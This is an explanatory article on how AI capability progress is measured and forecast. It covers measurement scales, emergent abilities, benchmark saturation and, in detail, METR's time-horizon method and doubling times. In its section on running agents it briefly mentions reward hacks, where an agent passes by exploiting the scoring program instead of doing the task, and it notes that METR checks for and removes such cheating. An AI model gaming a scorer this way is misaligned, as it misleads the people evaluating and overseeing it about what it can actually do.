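# Metrics for AI capability progress and what each implies for forecasts

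## Why the choice of scale shapes the trend

An AI capability metric is a number that measures how well an AI system performs some kind of work. Most metrics start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as fifty mathematics problems with a point for each correct final answer. Some metrics summarise progress more broadly. The time horizon is the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. The human share is the fraction of a stated group of qualified people that a system equals or beats. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score fitted to many benchmarks, and other measures count money or finished work.

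To forecast from a metric, an analyst plots the scores of frontier models (those at or near the best measured capability when released) against their release dates, fits a curve, and extends it to some level of interest. Release date is only a stand-in for what makes models better (computing power, data, training methods, money), so the forecast assumes that these inputs keep growing much as they did. It also assumes that the curve keeps its past shape, which depends on the units of the vertical axis. Recent models' scores rise in a roughly straight line on the ECI, while their time horizons rise exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis.

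### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which operations on their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. Cold, mild, warm and hot form an ordinal scale of temperature. Hot is above warm, but the labels don't show whether the step from mild to warm is as large as the step from warm to hot. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so it is a ratio scale, on which ratios are meaningful too. In kelvins, 20°C is about 293 and 10°C is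 about 283, a ratio of 1.04.

Claims about the pace of AI progress need at least an interval scale, since "progress sped up in 2024" compares two differences. The claim that capability grows exponentially also needs a true zero, because exponential growth means that capability multiplies by a constant factor in each period.

Benchmark scores measure right answers on a ratio scale, so a score of 20% means twice as many right answers as 10%. These ratios are harder to interpret when the score is used to measure ability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be odd to call them 50% better, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that researchers often choose metrics for ranking models correctly and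 typically don't require the distances between scores to mean anything.

If only the ranking of models is secure, any rescaling that preserves their order, such as taking logarithms, is as legitimate as the original scale. But such a rescaling can change the shape of the trend, turning a straight line into an exponential or an S-curve.

The S-curve that matters most here is the logistic curve, which turns the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty into a probability of success:

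$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

The probability of success is P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the system's ability, D is the task's difficulty, and a is a positive number that sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a system one unit above the task succeeds 73% of the time, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%, so the first unit adds 23 percentage points and the third adds 7. Equal increases in ability add equal amounts to the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). Chess ratings use the same formula with the opponent's strength in place of the difficulty.

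Now take seven imaginary models, released a year apart, whose ability rises by one unit a year, and a task of difficulty 3 (again with a = 1):

| Year | Ability | 2 to the power of ability | Success rate on the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 88% |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 95% |

Every column ranks the models identically. Ability rises in a straight line over time, two raised to that ability doubles every year, and the success rate follows an S-curve. If an analyst had only the success rates for years 0 to 2, a straight line through them would reach 70% in year 6, well below the actual rate. An exponential would fit the three points better, but it would pass 150% by year 4, which is impossible for a success rate. A logistic curve gets the later years right only because the numbers were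 generated from one.

### A task with ten steps

Success rates on hard tasks can stay near zero for a long time and then climb fast because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a task needs ten steps in a row, a system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the system completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

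| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

On a ten-step task, raising the success rate per step from 0.50 to 0.80 is a large improvement at every step, but it raises the whole-task score by only 11 points. Going from 0.80 to 0.99 raises it by about 80. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also notes that longer chains make the threshold sharper. With a hundred steps, 0.95 per step gives a whole-task score of less than 1%, and 0.99 gives 37%. These figures assume that each step succeeds or fails independently. That is a simplification, since a system may catch its own mistakes or carry one misreading through everything that follows, but the general shape doesn't depend much on it.

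Progress near 100% is also hard to see on a percentage axis. If per-step reliability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the share of ten-step tasks the system completes rises from 99% to 99.9%. That change barely shows on the chart, although the system fails a tenth as often.

Which metric matters depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers with coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right more often within that interval, but this accuracy can't exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to finish the longest tasks it can at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit. Cheap models eventually become about as good as expensive ones for the first engineer, while expensive models can keep their lead indefinitely for the second. Accuracy can also be put on an unbounded scale by counting the "nines" of reliability.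 In the paper's simplified model, the number of nines grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation spent on training, and halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computation. So one analyst can forecast convergence and another lasting inequality from the same data, and both can be right about the metric they chose.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their catalogue listed 137 such abilities. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and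 one with 175 billion got 80%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Their argument has the same structure as the ten-step task, with tokens (the fragments of text a language model writes one after another) in place of steps. Suppose the chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size. If a five-token answer must match exactly, the score is about p⁵, which stays low and then rises sharply. If the score is instead the number of wrong tokens, its expected value is about 5(1 − p), which falls gradually.

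"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 family models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the models' answers stayed fixed and only the metric changed, the jump became a smooth rise. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match; the earlier tests were too small to register it. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One was exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model put its highest probability on the correct option. The paper also produced "emergence" in image classifiers by giving credit only when the network labelled every image in a set correctly.

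The arithmetic is sound, and it shows that all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump by itself. It is less clear whether such scoring produced most of the reported jumps. The 92% figure is hard to weigh without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. Berti and colleagues also doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic ability, because if the correct sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 is one token off but wrong by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say they did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

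Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is not much use. He thought a smoother metric would be important if it could be used to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also pointed to jumps that remain under a smoother metric. When models transcribe words into the phonetic alphabet, even the loss (a continuous measure of how little probability the model gave to the correct text) breaks sharply from its earlier trend.

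Later experiments support him on the narrower point. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored models throughout training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and on a similar exam in Chinese. Accuracy improved abruptly once the training loss fell below a threshold, and so did two continuous metrics, including the probability the model gave to the correct option.

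Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that random variation between training runs can make progress look sudden, an explanation that fits neither camp. Researchers normally train one model per size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying the random seed within each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. As size increased, the fraction of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. The clusters remained when the models were scored on a continuous measure based on loss. A series with one model per size can therefore look like a jump or a steady climb, depending on which cluster each model falls into. These were toy models, along with partly reset language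 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of this random variation remains in frontier models.

This would also explain a result that Berti and colleagues report from Sun and Wang, who found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of publicly available models. Averaging over many models would smooth out real jumps in individual models.

The surveys *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) largely agree that a better metric removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the other 28, it was noisy, trendless, sometimes falling, or shaped like a sudden breakthrough. Changing the metric may make a few of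 these trends smooth, but forecasters can't assume a smooth trend without checking for one.

### Floors and ceilings in current benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between systems. The two scores come from different problem sets, since Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026).

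ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best frontier score was 0.5%, a revised figure given in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24 (*Claude Opus 5*, ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on September 3 (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026). The 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores because it comes from the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used context-management features OpenAI designed.

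Nobody could have extrapolated either rise from the first scores. A score of 5% on 50 problems means two or three were solved, and if we treat the problems as a random sample, the underlying success rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 15%. A single score also can't show how fast performance is improving. Even several scores near zero would have helped little, because a system can score 0.5% whether it is far from a gradual rise or just short of a sudden one.

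By late July, ARC-AGI-3 had two widely separated scores from which to forecast the early September score. With four months between them and six weeks to the next, a straight line gives 40%, an exponential gives more than 120%, and a logistic curve gives about 67%. The logistic curve comes closest to the actual 62.7%, but this is weak support for it because two points determine the curve exactly and leave no data to test it. This forecast also became possible only in late July, when a model was already scoring 30%.

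Once a benchmark score reaches its maximum, it stops rising whether or not the systems keep improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, estimates that leading benchmarks usually saturate in under two years. Someone then builds a harder benchmark, but its scores don't continue the old trend line. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that this leaves nothing on which to draw a long-term trend. A longer trend line needs a unit that easy and hard tests share, and one candidate is the time a task takes a person.

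## How a time horizon is computed

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research group, began publishing time horizons in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes.

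Task length is always measured in human time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

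### Tasks and human times

The original suite, which METR now calls TH1, had 170 tasks from three sets. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them so that models from before 2023 would have something to succeed at. HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, supplied 97 tasks of between 1 minute and 30 hours. The other 7 came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and METR counts each of those as eight hours long. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

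| Human time | Task |
| --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up simple facts on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom graphics-chip code |

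To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them. These baseliners had about five years' experience on average. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asked them to work as fast as they could. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no human timings and used researchers' estimates.

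A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean is the natural choice because the later calculation uses the logarithm of the time, and the geometric mean is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale.

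METR leaves failed attempts out of this average. Baseliners succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks but only 286 of 558 at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. If slower people are more likely to give up, the average is too short. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Running the agents

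The AI side of the comparison is an agent, meaning a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task, and METR now does six runs per task. Repeated runs are necessary because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

The method counts each run as either a success or a failure. Many tasks have only right and wrong outcomes. Where the score is continuous, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. For HCAST, the threshold is the score the baseliners were aiming for. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours, so an agent counts as completing one of these eight-hour tasks if it at least matches that average.

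Some tasks are variants of one another, and an agent that can solve one can probably solve the others. METR therefore groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks then counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

Before METR publishes a horizon, reviewers check the runs for reward hacks, in which the agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. They also check that the agent had a large enough token budget. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

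### Fitting the curve for one model

At this point METR has a length for each task and a record of successes and failures for each agent. It then fits a logistic curve for each agent:

$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is a positive number that sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR gets t from the baseliners and fits h and β to the agent's results. The formula is the same logistic curve as in the previous section, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%.

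The horizon is therefore a point on a fitted curve, not the longest task the model has completed. The model o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes even though it completed several tasks of more than four hours, because it failed at enough shorter ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first describes the horizon as the longest completed task, but then gives the regression correctly.

To see what β does, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. At 50% the odds are even and the logarithm is zero. So the log-odds fall by 1.386 as the task gets longer by a factor of 16/3.1 = 5.16, which is 2.37 doublings. This gives

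$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(16/3.1)} = \frac{1.386}{2.37} \approx 0.585 \text{ per doubling of task length}$$

That is the value if the logarithms in the formula have base 2. With natural logarithms the same curve has a β of about 0.845. Either way, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.56, and the model's predicted success rates are these:

| Task length | Predicted success |
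| --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 2 hours | 85% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 36% |
| 64 hours | 24% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate q:

$$h_q = h \times 2^{-\ln(q/(1-q))/\beta}$$

This comes to about 4 minutes for a 99% success rate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly. Broken tasks would also matter much more. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program that rejected every correct answer, no model could score above 99% on the suite.

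Models differ in β as well as in h. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a much larger gap for that model on the original suite, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. That makes β about 0.41. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but was no better than some older models at 80%, so the record would have meant little to anyone who needed reliable results.

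A flat curve also makes the 50% horizon harder to estimate precisely. Suppose the tasks happened to be unusually hard for Claude Opus 4.5, and its real success rate at 4 hours 49 minutes was 60% instead of 50%. Shifting the whole curve up to correct this error would nearly double the horizon. With a steeper curve, with a β of 0.585, the same correction would multiply the horizon by 1.6.

The 50% is also an average over tasks, and success rates vary a good deal between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a particular two-hour task, the agent may therefore succeed every time or never, rather than half the time.

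Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, would estimate each task's difficulty from which models solve it. METR instead bases difficulty on how long the task takes humans, so its results come in hours and minutes. This works only if human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI, and on average it is. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. But the formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

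### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\log_2 h = a + s \times \text{release date}$$

If the date is in days, s is the number of doublings per day and 1/s is the doubling time. For frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, so the horizon grew about 3.4-fold a year. The doubling time for 80% horizons was almost the same, at 204 days. METR also tried fitting a straight line to the horizons themselves and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted the data much worse.

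The 95% confidence interval for the 207 days runs from 166 to 240. The researchers estimated it with a bootstrap. They created 10,000 new suites by sampling at random from the original, first choosing task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of each task, with repeats allowed. They repeated the whole calculation for each new suite. The interval therefore reflects the effect of chance in which tasks were included, but only among tasks of the same general kind.

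Each model's horizon is much less certain than the slope, because errors in the horizons tend to be in the same direction. If the eight-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every strong model gets too long a horizon, and the trend line moves up without becoming much steeper. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

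### The larger suite and the measured series

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with a larger suite, TH1.1. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. The total rose from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute, but comparisons on the same tasks suggest that this had only a small effect on the horizons.

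Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1. However, people had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had first appeared at 14 hours 30 minutes and went down to about 12 hours. All the horizons in this table come from TH1.1, but some of them predate the correction:

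| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | before |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | before |
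| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5–66 h | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 h | – | after |

The figures down to Claude Opus 4.5 are from METR's January table, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Twelve hours is 2.25 times 320 minutes. If the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's figure by the full 20%, the like-for-like factor would be 2.8.

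METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the estimate is much less precise than the single figure suggests. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model solves and tasks that it doesn't. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to limit its horizon from above. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee is right that, with an interval this wide, nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

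The suite reached its limit with Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the model on May 8, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports the model's horizon as roughly 16 hours, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports it as at least 16 hours. "At least" is the better wording because the suite could hardly have distinguished a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

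The doubling times depend on the suite and on the starting year:

| Suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TH1, 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4-fold |
| TH1, January 2026 table | since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6-fold |
| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
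| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | – | 10-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | – | 17-fold |

TH1.1 gives the same 196-day doubling time as TH1 for the period since 2019, partly because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new suite.

The new suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 without any change in the models. Older models' horizons fell, by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4, while newer models' horizons rose, by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Each doubling time is valid for its own suite, so a forecaster who uses one is also choosing a set of tasks.

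The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting model. The horizon doubled about every 151 days between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but every 116 days between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The November version came out eight months after the first with almost the same horizon, so starting from the first adds eight months of almost no growth and lengthens the estimate. These two-point figures are cruder than METR's regressions, which use all the frontier models in the period.

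All of the doubling times in the table predate the March correction, which probably affects them less than it affects the horizons. The horizon doubled six times between GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5. A 20% cut at the top end removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by roughly 5%.

### The update of November 2026

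METR's answer to the ceiling came on November 20, 2026, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update is about public models' abilities in the kind of work that could speed up AI research itself. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. (The summary gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but the 2025 paper's figure was about seven.)

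The improvement is clearest on tasks whose results a program can check. Developers train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This has worked well for coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where people may not know for a long time whether the choice was good. Every task in the earlier suites was scored automatically, so results on them could not show whether progress on checkable work carries over to work that depends on judgement.

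METR therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These reports are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. The ratings do suggest improvement over the year, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

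Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Computing a time horizon requires scoring each run as a success or a failure. When the task is to design an evaluation, that score depends on the opinion of a few experts, who have to spend time on every attempt. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

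OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same week, gives figures from the company's own work that allow a rough comparison. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. If we put each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and apply METR's formula, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months.

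Each of these horizons is based on only two groups of tasks, and the March figure is well outside the range of the data. Even so, the October value is far below the estimate of about 6 hours that METR had made for GPT-5.2 on METR's own tasks eight months earlier. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI finds its models weaker on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. Some of the gap may come from the human times, since an employee who knows the code needs less time for a task than METR's baseliners would. The type of work also makes a large difference. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

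## What a time horizon depends on

METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 depends on choices about tasks, human times and curves, and other reasonable choices give other numbers. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, recalculated it in several ways in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
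| --- | --- |
| None | 12 h |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the public tasks and correct for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours. Most of the changes Barry tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raise the 80% horizons. None of these changes affects the horizons nearly as much as the choice of success rate. He thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than anything in the analysis.

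### The success threshold

A model's time horizon depends on the success rate required. In the previous section, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.585 per doubling had a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, which is 7.85 halvings shorter. The 99% horizon also depends heavily on β. With a β of 0.41, the value for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, a model with the same 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of 24 seconds.

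The threshold has much less effect on the growth rate. If β stays the same from one model to the next, horizons at every success rate have the same doubling time, and the 99% horizon reaches any given length 7.85 doublings after the 50% horizon does. This delay is about four and a half years with the 207-day doubling time, or just under two years with the 89-day one.

Many commentators were alarmed when Claude Mythos Preview appeared on METR's chart in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low and arbitrary bar. He pointed out that the model had plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80%, and that METR has no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether the trend holds at those rates.

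Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is little evidence of reliability, and METR agrees. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR writes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, and that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate all tasks shorter than X. But METR can estimate horizons most securely at the 50% level, and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same pace, so the improvement extends to more reliable performance. A 50% success rate is also more useful when results are quick to check, because someone who can tell a good result from a bad one in a minute can run the agent again.

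### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

$$P = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. As in the ten-step task, but with steps of any size, the agent has to complete every step and can't recover from a mistake. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, or about a seventieth.

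Ord judged that his curve, which has one parameter instead of two, fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own curve. It predicts that 80% horizons are a third as long as 50% horizons, which is somewhat too optimistic. Kwa and colleagues found that they were between a quarter and a sixth as long.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive. With h again as the 50% horizon, it is

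$$P = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When k is 1, this is Ord's curve. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for the human baseliners. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate.

The constant rate is therefore the worst of the three curves, but the data can hardly separate the other two. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve was better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven, with a slight overall advantage for the logistic. Barry tested how well each curve predicted tasks left out of the fit and also found little difference. Yet the curves give very different horizons at high success rates. For a 16-hour model, with Ord's typical k of 0.6, they compare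 like this:

| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 3 h 6 min | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 1 h 11 min | 2 h 26 min | 42 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 14 min | 50 s |
| 99.9% | 16 s | 83 s | 1 s |

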